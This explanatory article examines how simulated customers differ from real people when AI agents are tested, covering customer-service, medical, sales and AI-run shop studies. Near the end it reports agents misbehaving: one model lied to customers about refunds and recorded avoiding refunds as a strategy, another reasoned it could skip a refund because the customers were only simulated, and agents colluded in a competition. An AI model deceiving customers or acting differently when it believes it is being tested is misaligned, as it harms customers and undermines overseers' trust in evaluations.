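The simulated customer represented Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English least accurately. Among Americans of all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The 50% success rate with simulated customers was therefore accurate for the first group but more than ten points too high for the second. The gap between the two groups was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English.

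The difference between the dialect groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences in success between countries were not significant. All the Standard American English speakers in the analysis were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the comparison can't completely separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

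The agent also failed for different reasons with simulated customers than with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the conversations with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people, and the customer alone in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. People misread the task, left things out or asked for only part of what the instruction said. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's use of its tools and might neglect its ability to notice that a customer is confused.

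Prompts had mixed effects here too. Asking the simulated customer to be less polite improved calibration for speakers of African American Vernacular English, Indians and Kenyans, but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English and Nigerians. Giving the customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points. The equivalent prompt for Kenya, with a home in Nairobi, increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points.

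### Medical advice from the same models

A test that is too easy can do more harm in medicine than in customer service. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a description of somebody falling ill at home and imagined being that person. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios.

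Participants in three groups could ask a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for help. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. Finally, they ran 300 simulated conversations in which a language model replaced the participants, played the patient and consulted the same chatbots.

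| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people without one, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. Scores for naming conditions were lower with simulated patients than when the model was given the whole scenario, so the simulated test was more realistic in that respect. Scores for choosing care were no lower.

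The transcripts show that the real participants often left out symptoms and didn't use some of the models' good suggestions. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. Each model mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds or more of its conversations, about twice as often as participants included one in their final answer. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, only about a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

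These are mostly inaccurate reactions, in the sense used earlier. The simulated patient describes symptoms and weighs advice more competently than many people do, so an agent would get less practice at asking careful questions to draw out a missing symptom.

A simulator with inflated scores could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were most likely to go wrong. Bean and colleagues tested this by fitting a line that predicted people's success in each scenario from the simulated patients' success. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people. For choosing the level of care, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not predict where people would struggle.

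The slopes for care are low partly because the simulated patients were so uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose wrongly. Real participants in the same situation disagreed. Two of them sent a model very similar messages describing a bleed around the brain and got opposite advice, with one told to lie down in a dark room.

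The chatbots in this experiment date from 2024, and current models have more medical knowledge. That may not help much with the failures Bean and colleagues found, since the older models already named a relevant condition nearly every time they were given the full description. A newer model would have to be better at asking for details the patient had left out and at making its best suggestion clear. The experiment also simulated patients in one fairly simple way, so a better simulator might predict people's results more accurately.

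### Whether a simulator can still pick the better agent

Even if simulated tests inflate scores, they can still show which of two agents is better, as long as they inflate both scores equally, as in the messaging example. Defenders of these tests can argue that this comparison is mostly what developers want. Neither *τ-bench* study can show whether simulated customers inflate all agents' scores equally, because each tested only one agent with people.

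*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested AI assistants with both real and simulated users. In the human tests, 107 paid participants worked with nine language models, which either tutored them on mathematics problems or helped them with documents such as emails and blog posts. Participants rated the assistant after each of the 909 conversations. GPT-4o then played the user in the same tasks, and another language model rated the assistants in those conversations.

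To compare the two sets of ratings, the researchers sorted the conversations for each kind of task into 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. They calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if people and the simulator put the groups in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. When the simulated user had only the task and some background, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of the user raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. The profile describes what the person knows or prefers and how they write, including how long their messages are and whether they ask for clarification.

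For ratings that follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.70 means that simulated and human ratings agree on which of two groups is better roughly three times in four. At 0.55, they agree about seven times in ten. That is clearly better than chance, at less than 3% of the cost of the human ratings. It may be accurate enough to discard the weakest of a dozen candidates, but it is weak evidence for choosing between the best two.

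Three features of the study make even this figure hard to apply to a new agent. First, the groups differ in difficulty as well as in assistant, so part of the correlation could come from the simulator predicting that hard problems go badly with any tutor. Second, in the document task, people rated all the assistants similarly except two small models that did worse, so there were few clear differences to detect. Third, GPT-4o extracted each profile from the person's real conversation with an assistant, so the simulator started with information about how the person had behaved in the same conversation whose rating it had to match. Dou and colleagues went on to rank 18 assistants, including GPT-5, which none of their participants had tried.

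The defence is also weaker for agents that have trained on simulated users. The nine assistants in *SimulatorArena* were general models that had not been trained to score well with its simulator. In the Berkeley experiment, the role-player scored two trained assistants almost equally, but people clearly preferred one. Rankings go wrong when only one agent exploits the simulator's lack of a human reaction. An agent that keeps asking customers to confirm their details could rank above a quicker one, because the extra questions prevent errors and the simulated customer never minds answering them.

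### People who are paid to stay

The human results in these studies also understate some reactions, because the participants were playing a part. The person playing Mei Davis doesn't own the water bottle, isn't in debt, and gets nothing from the refund. They have no reason of their own to leave when the agent is slow, and they have some reason to stay until the end, as the participants in the Berkeley study did.

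Seshadri and colleagues told participants that their goal was to complete every request in the task, but also asked them to behave naturally and let them withdraw without penalty. In the Carnegie Mellon study, by Zhou and colleagues, participants ended the conversation when they believed the task had finished. GPT-5 then checked whether each participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. In a sample of 51 that one of the researchers also judged, GPT-5 rejected 15, including six that the researcher considered acceptable. GPT-5 could easily mistake someone who lost patience and quit for someone who hadn't tried, so the check may have removed some of the behaviour that simulators lack.

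In the medical experiment, 101 people dropped out after being assigned to a group, between 20 and 30 from each of the four groups. Bean and colleagues found no sign that any of the chatbots caused more people to leave, and excluded the 101 from the results. Excluding dropouts is normal in surveys, but it means the success rates describe only the people who finished.

Customers with a real complaint might leave sooner than paid participants when an agent wastes their time, or persist longer because they need their money back, so we can't be sure whether testing with them would raise or lower the scores. The 63.6% success rate with people is a better guide to real service than the 77.8% with a simulator, but it still comes from participants who had nothing to lose by waiting. To learn when people give up on an agent, researchers need to study customers who can spend their own money elsewhere.

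## A sales agent's real and simulated customers

Most customers leave sales conversations, so these conversations make it possible to study people who are free to leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares real and simulated customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers are parents looking for a partner for an adult child, and an AI sales agent chats with them about paying for help. Unlike the paid participants in the *τ-bench* studies, the real customers had no assigned goal and spent their own money if they bought.

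Of the 2,790 conversations in the data, 793 ended in a verified payment. Chen cut off each buyer's conversation at the moment of payment, because later messages about using the service would have revealed the outcome.

### One reply at a time

A simulated customer who says something the real one didn't will get a different answer from the agent, and after a few turns the two conversations have little in common. Chen avoided this by returning to the real conversation for every measurement, in four steps:

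1. Stop a real conversation just before one of the parent's messages. Chen did this 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each parent's messages, and calls each stopping point a probe.
2. Give a language model the conversation so far and a profile of the family (such as the child's age, job and income), and ask it to write the parent's next message.
3. Have a language model assign both the real message and the simulated one to one of five stages.
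4. Compare the two labels, separately for parents who eventually paid and parents who didn't.

The stages measure how close the parent seems to a purchase: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The depth bias at a probe is

D = stage of the simulated message − stage of the real message.

At one probe, a real parent who never bought wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent, continuing the same conversation, asked "How much?" The labelling model classed the real reply as resisting (0) and the simulated reply as considering (3). The depth bias is therefore +3, so the simulated parent seemed three stages closer to buying.

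Suppose the same conversation had a bias of 0 at its second probe and −1 at its third (invented values). Its average bias would be (3 + 0 − 1)/3, or about +0.67. Chen averaged the conversations within each group and then took the difference:

Δ = average bias for non-buyers − average bias for buyers.

A positive contrast Δ means that the simulator exaggerates interest more for people who won't buy than for people who will.

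### Less resistance and more deliberation

In the main experiment, Claude simulated the parent in 374 conversations, about half of them with buyers. The average bias was +0.09 for buyers and +0.40 for non-buyers, a difference of 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.46). When a DeepSeek model simulated the parent in 200 conversations, the difference was 0.330.

A bias of 0.40 is less than half a stage, but it comes from large changes in some of the replies:

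| Share of messages | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Non-buyers deciding | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Buyers resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulator replaced many refusals and noncommittal replies with questions about the price or promises to think it over, which Chen calls the disengagement deficit. The share of non-buyers at the deciding stage stayed the same, so the simulator didn't add customers who were about to pay.

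The table doesn't support Chen's further conclusion that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly. Simulated buyers deliberated much more than real ones. Their average bias is small partly because positive and negative errors cancel out. The bias was +0.20 at the early probes, +0.28 at the middle ones and −0.20 at the late ones, when real buyers were close to paying and simulated buyers lagged behind.

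The study's title also goes beyond what the study measured. Every probe falls where the real parent wrote a message, and the simulator must write one too. The data therefore show how often people express resistance, which may come before dropout, but not how often they stop replying. A simulated parent could resist at the right rate and still never drop out.

### What an agent would learn from these customers

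Chen also sorted 595 probes by what the sales agent had just done. The table shows four of the six kinds of action.

| Agent's previous action | Real customers considering | Simulated customers considering | Real customers resisting | Simulated customers resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Made a sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
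| Pushed for a decision | 41.4% | 52.1% | 18.9% | 10.7% |
| Answered an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% | 31.9% | 29.8% |

A sales pitch looks much more effective in simulation than it is. If an agent earned a point whenever the customer's next message showed deliberation, 100 pitches would earn about 75 points from simulated customers and 45 from real ones. Neutral questions would earn about the same number of points from simulated and real customers. Training in this simulator would encourage the agent to pitch more often, including to parents who in reality would say they were busy.

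That is Chen's argument for why training on such customers would reward pressure. It is an inference, since Chen did not train an agent, and the size of the effect would depend on the reward. Ranking the kinds of action by how often deliberation follows gives the same order for real and simulated customers, so an agent rewarded only for deliberation would favour pitches with either. The exaggeration matters more when pitching can also do harm, such as driving customers away for good, because an agent could then choose the wrong amount of pressure, as in the messaging example. A reward for completed payments would be harder to inflate with a single reply, since the simulator produced no extra decisions to buy.

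The evidence that the error is specific to pressure is also mixed. For deliberation, the difference after a pitch is too large to be chance. For resistance, the simulator fell short by 8.2 percentage points both after a push for a decision and after a neutral question. Chen singles out the shortfall after the push as statistically significant (p = 0.046), but one such result among twelve comparisons is weak evidence.

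A simulator could also be wrong about which pitch works. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models' judgments of persuasive arguments with people's. Agreement was slight, between 0.079 and 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. An agent that practised on them might learn to recite credentials to a parent who is worried about a lonely daughter.

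### Telling the customer it may lose interest

Chen then tried the obvious fix and told the simulated parent, in a new prompt, that real parents are not always cooperative. The simulated parent could be uninterested, stall, change the subject or not answer. It was to stay cold if it had been cold before, and not to feign interest out of politeness.

| Simulated parent | Bias for non-buyers | Bias for buyers | Average bias | Contrast |
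|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.24 | 0.304 |
| Told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | −0.04 | 0.285 |

This instruction changed behaviour, unlike the permission to leave in the Berkeley experiment, which the role-players almost never used. Simulated non-buyers now resisted nearly as often as real ones, and the average bias almost disappeared. The contrast between buyers and non-buyers barely changed, because simulated buyers also resisted more. Chen concludes that the instruction moved the error from one group to the other without making the simulator better at identifying which customers should lose interest.

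A simulator can therefore have the right average dropout rate and still be wrong about which customers leave. Suppose 10% of real customers leave after a patient answer and 50% leave after a pushy one. If an agent gives the two kinds of answer equally often, 30% leave overall. A simulator in which 30% leave after either answer would pass a check of the average, but an agent trained in it would not learn that patient answers keep more customers.

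In *SimGym*, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit to general instructions when they simulated shoppers for the e-commerce company Shopify. They used the simulated shoppers to predict whether a redesign would raise or lower the share of visitors who put something in their cart, and compared the predictions with real results from 50 shops. When the simulated shoppers were told only what product to look for, the predicted direction was right for 51% of shops. When they were also told not to buy unless the product and the shop inspired enough confidence, the figure was 44%. Both results are consistent with guessing. The figure rose to 77% when the researchers also gave each shopper a profile based on the clicks of that shop's real visitors. Unlike the instruction, the profiles captured differences between shoppers. However, the study predicted reactions to page designs and did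 not measure whether the right shoppers left.

### Should the simulator know who will buy?

Chen treats a contrast of zero as the sign of a faithful simulator. But the simulator is given only the profile and the conversation so far, and even a perfect one couldn't always predict from these who will buy.

Even a perfect simulator can appear biased in opposite directions for buyers and non-buyers. Two parents might have identical profiles and conversations up to a probe. One then writes "Busy" (stage 0) and never buys, while the other asks about the price (stage 3) and later pays. A perfect simulator would produce each reply half the time, for an average stage of 1.5. Its bias would be +1.5 for the non-buyer and −1.5 for the buyer, a contrast of 3.

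Statisticians know this problem from weather and economic forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared the best possible forecast of a random quantity with one that was deliberately 2.5 units too high. Over all cases, the average error was 0.64 for the good forecast and 2.51 for the bad one. Over only the cases with the highest outcomes, the bad forecast had the smaller average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a supermarket example. If an item sells no units on some day, any forecast above zero was too high, even a sensible one. Tichy recommends grouping the cases by forecast and then checking the outcomes in each group.

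A simulator that makes no mistakes would therefore tend to have a positive bias for non-buyers and a negative one for buyers, and the two would balance out overall. Chen's instructed simulator fits this pattern, but the original one doesn't, because it was too optimistic about both groups. Chen's sample contained about as many buyers as non-buyers, but only 28% of all the parents bought. If we weight the two groups by their shares of all the parents, the average bias is +0.31 for the original simulator and about +0.02 for the instructed one. The instruction may have worked better than Chen concludes.

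The instructed simulator might instead be resisting at random, which would also produce a small average bias. Tichy's method could help test this. If real parents resist more often at the probes where the simulated parent resists than at the others, the simulator is responding to something in the conversation that also affects real parents. Otherwise, it is only resisting at about the right rate.

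The timing of the contrast fits both readings. It was 0.05 at the early probes, 0.15 at the middle ones and 0.71 at the late ones, so the late probes account for more than three-quarters of the total. Chen's explanation is that real non-buyers gradually lose interest and simulated ones don't. But the late probes come just before payment for buyers, whose conversations Chen cut at that point, and shortly before the conversation ended for non-buyers. A simulator that isn't told the conversation is about to end would have trouble matching either group.

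How well a simulator should separate buyers from non-buyers depends on how much a conversation reveals about its outcome. Research on telephone sales suggests that it can reveal a lot. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) trained a language model to predict from the first minute of a sales call whether the call would fail. Given one failed call and one successful call, the model would rate the failed one as more likely to fail about 94% of the time. If parents' chats are nearly as revealing, a good simulator should separate the two groups fairly well, and much of Chen's contrast is a real error. Chen did not measure how much the chats in the matchmaking data reveal about their outcomes.

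The comparison by sales tactic avoids this problem because the simulator has access to the agent's latest action. A perfect simulator would deliberate after a pitch about as often as real customers do, regardless of which customers eventually buy. The 45.3% and 75.2% are therefore stronger evidence than the contrast that the simulator reacts wrongly.

### One service and one author

Chen worked alone with data from one service, and notes that the finding about buyers and non-buyers still needs replication elsewhere. The setting is unusual because parents negotiate on behalf of their children and Chinese norms of politeness favour indirect refusals. A parent who says they are "busy" may be refusing or may actually be busy.

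A language model labelled the messages, and Chen did not check its labels against human ones. Using the same model for real and simulated messages removes errors that depend only on the conversation so far, but not errors that depend on how a message is written. If the model labels curt messages as resistance, and real non-buyers are curt, it will exaggerate the contrast. Chen repeated the labelling with a DeepSeek model on 150 conversations and got a contrast of 0.351. This makes it less likely that the contrast comes from a quirk of one model, though two language models could mislabel short messages in the same way. With these labels, the bias for buyers rose to +0.20, so the simulator's apparent accuracy with buyers depended partly on which model did the labelling.

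The result holds without treating the five stages as equal steps. When Chen counted only whether a message showed resistance, the simulator still suppressed resistance more among non-buyers than among buyers. When neither the real nor the simulated message showed resistance, the difference between the two groups was weak and could have been chance.

Testing single replies doesn't show what happens over a whole simulated conversation. At each probe, the simulated parent continues a real conversation in which the parent has already been cool or curt. In a fully simulated conversation, one unrealistically keen reply would prompt the agent to pitch again, and the error might grow, as Chen expects but did not test.

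The closest thing to an independent check is a study of online shopping, *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025). Lu, Huang and colleagues used 31,865 real Amazon sessions, 86% of which ended without a purchase. Like Chen, they gave language models the real history and asked for the next action. The models often continued the session or bought something when the person had closed the window, and they made too many purchases overall. That overall excess doesn't depend on sorting sessions by outcome, so it supports Chen's broader finding that simulated customers are too willing, but it doesn't show whether the error is larger for one group.

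Training on real sessions helped. On a measure that penalises both missed purchases and false ones, the best prompted model scored 20.0%, while a much smaller model trained on the sessions scored 33.9%, which is still low. The prompted models were from 2024 and early 2025. The models saw only the text of each page, not the product photographs that might have put a shopper off.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) provides smaller-scale evidence for the same conclusion. Simulated shoppers who were free to buy nothing still put a product in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions.

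Chen tested only role-playing simulators, so one trained on dialogues might do better. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) describes CustomerLM, a simulated customer trained on more than 8,000 annotated sales dialogues. Its developers then used 268 pairs of better and worse replies to train it not to talk like an assistant or slip into the salesperson's role. Neither correction concerns when a customer should lose interest, so any improvement there would have to come from training on the dialogues.

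### Learning when to stop

An agent that practises in simulation need not become pushier. *SPAR* (2026) improved an agent's sales strategies in simulation and then tested them on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace, with more than 30,000 merchants in each group. Compared with an agent working from a plain prompt, the new agent raised the rate of completed sales by 15.8% while contacting merchants 9.2% less often. This is strong evidence against the general claim that training in simulation makes agents pressure customers. It leaves Chen's narrower claim open, because the trial compared sales methods, not simulators with and without realistic refusals. The trial also counted only sales made within seven days of the last contact, so the figures don't show whether merchants tired of the agent later.

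Manzoor and colleagues used recordings of real sales calls instead of simulated customers. In the 11,627 calls, a European telecoms company offered its mobile subscribers an electricity contract. Only 5.5% of the calls ended in a sale, and the failed ones took up 82% of the salespeople's time. The researchers trained a language model to decide during a call whether to end it.

The researchers worked out the best decision for each recorded call in hindsight. Waiting takes time that the salesperson could spend on somebody else, and a sale earns a fixed reward, so it is best to quit at the first opportunity if the call ended without a sale and to stay on if it ended with one. The model then learned to make those decisions from the words spoken so far. This works without a simulator because quitting ends the call, so nobody has to guess how the customer would have replied.

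On 2,438 calls kept out of training, a version that could quit after 60 or 90 seconds would have cut total call time by 36% and lost at most four of 132 sales. A version that could also quit after 30 seconds would have saved 54% of the time. If salespeople spent the saved time on new calls with the same chance of success, Manzoor and colleagues estimate that sales would rise by 37%. They calculated these gains from past calls and did not run a field trial.

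The calls also show why a simulator needs more than explicit refusals. The phrase "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested") best predicted that a salesperson would give up, but customers rarely said it early in a call. The model detected earlier signs, such as the salesperson not having reached the right person. A simulated customer who stayed keen until refusing would give an agent no practice at noticing the earlier signs.

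An agent can learn from recorded calls when to give up on a sale, but not how to win back a customer whose interest is fading, because the recordings don't show how the customer would have reacted to something the salesperson never said.

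## An AI shopkeeper in simulation and in a real shop

Customers in a real shop respond to the agent itself, so a test there can capture reactions that recorded calls lack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published a simulated vending-machine business in February 2025. By the end of March it had an agent running a real shop in an office, and it has since opened larger shops. The simulated customers follow a short published formula, so readers can easily see which reactions they lack.

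### Customers who follow a formula

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a language model $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The model can search the web, send emails, check its stock and bank balance, and keep notes. It needs the notes because it sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, or roughly 20,000 words. It instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to fill the machine, collect the cash or set prices. Each tool call takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the model fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Runs usually take 5 to 10 hours of real time.

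The agent buys its stock from simulated suppliers. It looks up real wholesalers and emails them, but GPT-4o writes their replies the next day, using facts about each company from a web search. The agent can try to negotiate. If it places a proper order, the goods arrive a few days later.

Customers don't write anything. Once a day, the simulator calculates the sales of each product:

sales = base sales × price factor × calendar and weather × variety, plus random noise.

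GPT-4o sets three values for each product in advance: the usual price, the number sold per day at that price, and the price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to a change in price. Suppose the simulator expects to sell 10 cans of cola a day at $2.00, with an elasticity of −1.5 (invented values). If the agent charges $2.40, 20% more, the simplest version of the formula cuts sales by 30%, to 7 cans. A sunny weekend with a multiplier of 1.3 raises that to 9.1. A good variety of products increases sales, but too many options can reduce them by up to half. The simulator then adds the noise, rounds the result, and caps it at the number of cans in the machine.

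These customers respond sensibly to prices, but the formula carries nothing over from one day to the next. If the machine is empty for a month, they return at the usual rate as soon as the agent refills it. They can't ask for a discount, request something absurd as a joke, complain about a stale snack or tell their colleagues that the shopkeeper is easy to persuade. The agent bargains only as a buyer, so it loses no money if it tends to give way to anyone who asks nicely for a lower price.

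### What the scores compare

In Backlund and Petersson's paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,217.93 over five runs, compared with $844.05 for a human. This is weak evidence that the model was the better shopkeeper, because only one person played, once, for five hours. That run covered 67 simulated days, while Claude kept selling for 102 days on average. The score also counts unsold stock at its purchase price, and only one of Claude's five runs ended with more cash than the $500 it started with.

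In its worst run, Claude sold nothing. It assumed that an order still in transit had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the $2 daily fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. Other models made the same mistake about deliveries, so the simulation was already useful for finding some serious failures.

*Vending-Bench 2*, the successor, lasts a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. In February 2026, Inc. reported balances of about $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.7 had taken the lead by June and kept it after two newer Claude models came out. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, nearly eight times Opus 4.6's balance.

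Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version in which each agent has its own machine and can email its rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 won a contest there with an average balance of $11,182. That figure isn't comparable with the single-agent scores, because it depends on what the rivals do.

### A month in Anthropic's office

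Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler. The customers were mostly Anthropic staff, who could message Claudius on the company's Slack.

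The shop lost money. Its value fell most sharply after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, bought a lot of them, and offered them for less than it had paid.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It issued many discount codes, let people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned whether a 25% staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

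Claudius also made mistakes that no one had talked it into. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also kept charging $3.00 for a cola that employees could take free from the fridge next to it, even after a customer pointed this out.

Anthropic suggested that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too ready to agree to requests, and that it lacked the instructions and business tools it needed. Petersson said in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that the biggest reason for the difference from the simulation was that customers could interact with the agent. The two explanations are compatible, because being too ready to agree hurts an agent only when people can make requests of it.

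Other shops and models had the same problem. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, run by six language models. The machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods to over 500 people, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. One agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000, but the agent later cancelled orders from that promotion, so the figure reflects what it had promised rather than goods it delivered.

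### Better tools and tired customers

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius also got customer-tracking software, a web browser for checking prices, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It could now always see what it had paid for each item. New instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request, and Anthropic considers this requirement among the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

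A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Counting only discounts would have made the problem look nearly solved, even though the shop was also giving money away through refunds and credits. The chief executive approved Claudius's requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the chief executive shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same model.

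Better prompts eventually helped Claudius resist unwise discounts, but Anthropic acknowledges that the staff had also begun to tire of pressing for them. When customers stop testing a weakness, losses fall even if the weakness remains, so the improvement in profits can't all be credited to the new model and tools.

The staff had partly moved on to other tricks. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a large order of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. The reporters persuaded the agent to give snacks away, according to Saporiti in the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*.

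### A store and a café

In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to bigger businesses because running vending machines was "too easy for them now", according to its launch announcement. In April the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. SFist (2026) reports that Luna, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a budget of up to $100,000, got the store ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff. Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026).

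The company also opened a café in Stockholm that month, with Google's Gemini in charge. Willison (2026) reports that the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The agent also agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) gives this as part of the reason for replacing Gemini with GPT-5.5.

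GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate, but may have been too strict. It turned down an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free. Petersson thought the offer was worthwhile, though nobody knows whether it would have paid off. The café's results seemed to improve after GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini, but Gemini had managed the café during the burst of publicity around its opening, so the two models faced different demand. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reported in August that both the store and the café were still struggling to make a profit.

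At the café, GPT-5.5 also misread missing data. When asked to justify the opening hours, it checked the sales records, found nothing sold before opening or after closing, and took this as evidence that the café was open at the right times. But the café had never tried any other hours, so the records couldn't have shown such sales.

### Which failures the simulation could have shown

The failures have different causes, and better simulated customers would expose only some of them.

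| Failure in a real shop | Could the original Vending-Bench have shown it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts and free items on request | No, because customers couldn't ask | Missing feedback, which hid the model's eagerness to please |
| Metal cubes sold below cost | Partly, because an agent could set prices too low | Unusual requests, no check of costs, and tools that didn't show the purchase price |
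| Charging for a drink that was free nearby | No, because the formula ignored nearby alternatives | Surroundings missing from the simulation, and the model's failure to act on a warning |
| Invented payment account | Not this case, but agents did misread other facts | The model's own error |
| Eggs without a stove, no staff scheduled | No, because a vending machine needs neither | The model's own errors in a harder job |

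The discounts are the clearest case of feedback missing from the simulation. That omission explains why the test didn't reveal Claude's weakness, but not why Claude had it, since Anthropic hadn't trained a model specially for shopkeeping. The shops therefore provide evidence about testing agents on simulated customers, but little about training agents on them.

The cubes are harder to classify. Claudius might never have stocked them without the joking request, but a request for an unusual item is harmless if the shopkeeper checks the cost. Claudius's pricing improved later, after it could see its costs and had to do research first, which suggests that the tools and instructions mattered a great deal.

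### Why the comparison is only suggestive

The $2,217.93 figure is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the office shop used Claude Sonnet 3.7 with different tools and products. Each phase of the shop was a single run, and *Vending-Bench* shows how much the same model's results can vary between runs. No person ran the office shop under the same conditions, so we can't tell how much money a human would have made from these customers.

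Andon Labs reports that customers at every location typically tried to fool its agents several times a day, and accepts that this may make the test less realistic. The simulated shop faced no pressure for discounts, while the office shops probably faced more than an ordinary shop would.

The repeated *τ-bench* tests kept the agent and tasks the same and changed only the customer. A similar experiment could start by comparing two versions of Vending-Bench, one with the original formula and one in which some customers also send messages asking for a better price. If the same agent earned much less in the second version, the difference would measure how much those requests reduced its earnings.

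### What the makers changed

Andon Labs revised the simulation after running real shops. Epoch AI describes *Vending-Bench 2* as building on lessons from real-world deployments, and lists dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds among the additions. The original had no customer complaints. The list doesn't include customers who haggle for discounts, though they had caused a lot of trouble in the office.

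Adding the refund demands revealed a different kind of misconduct. Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds, Inc. reports. In a year-end note quoted by Claude World, the model listed avoiding refunds as a strategy that had "saved hundreds of dollars over the year." The note doesn't prove that the strategy raised profits, since an agent can't see the sales it has lost. But if simulated customers complain and then keep buying as before, refusing every refund is the most profitable policy. A simulator should also model the consequences of complaints, such as customers who stop coming or warn their colleagues.

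A newer model, Claude Fable 5, sometimes recognised that the customers weren't real. Andon Labs reports that, while considering a refund, the model reasoned that it could skip the payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A refusal made for that reason doesn't show how the model would treat a real customer.

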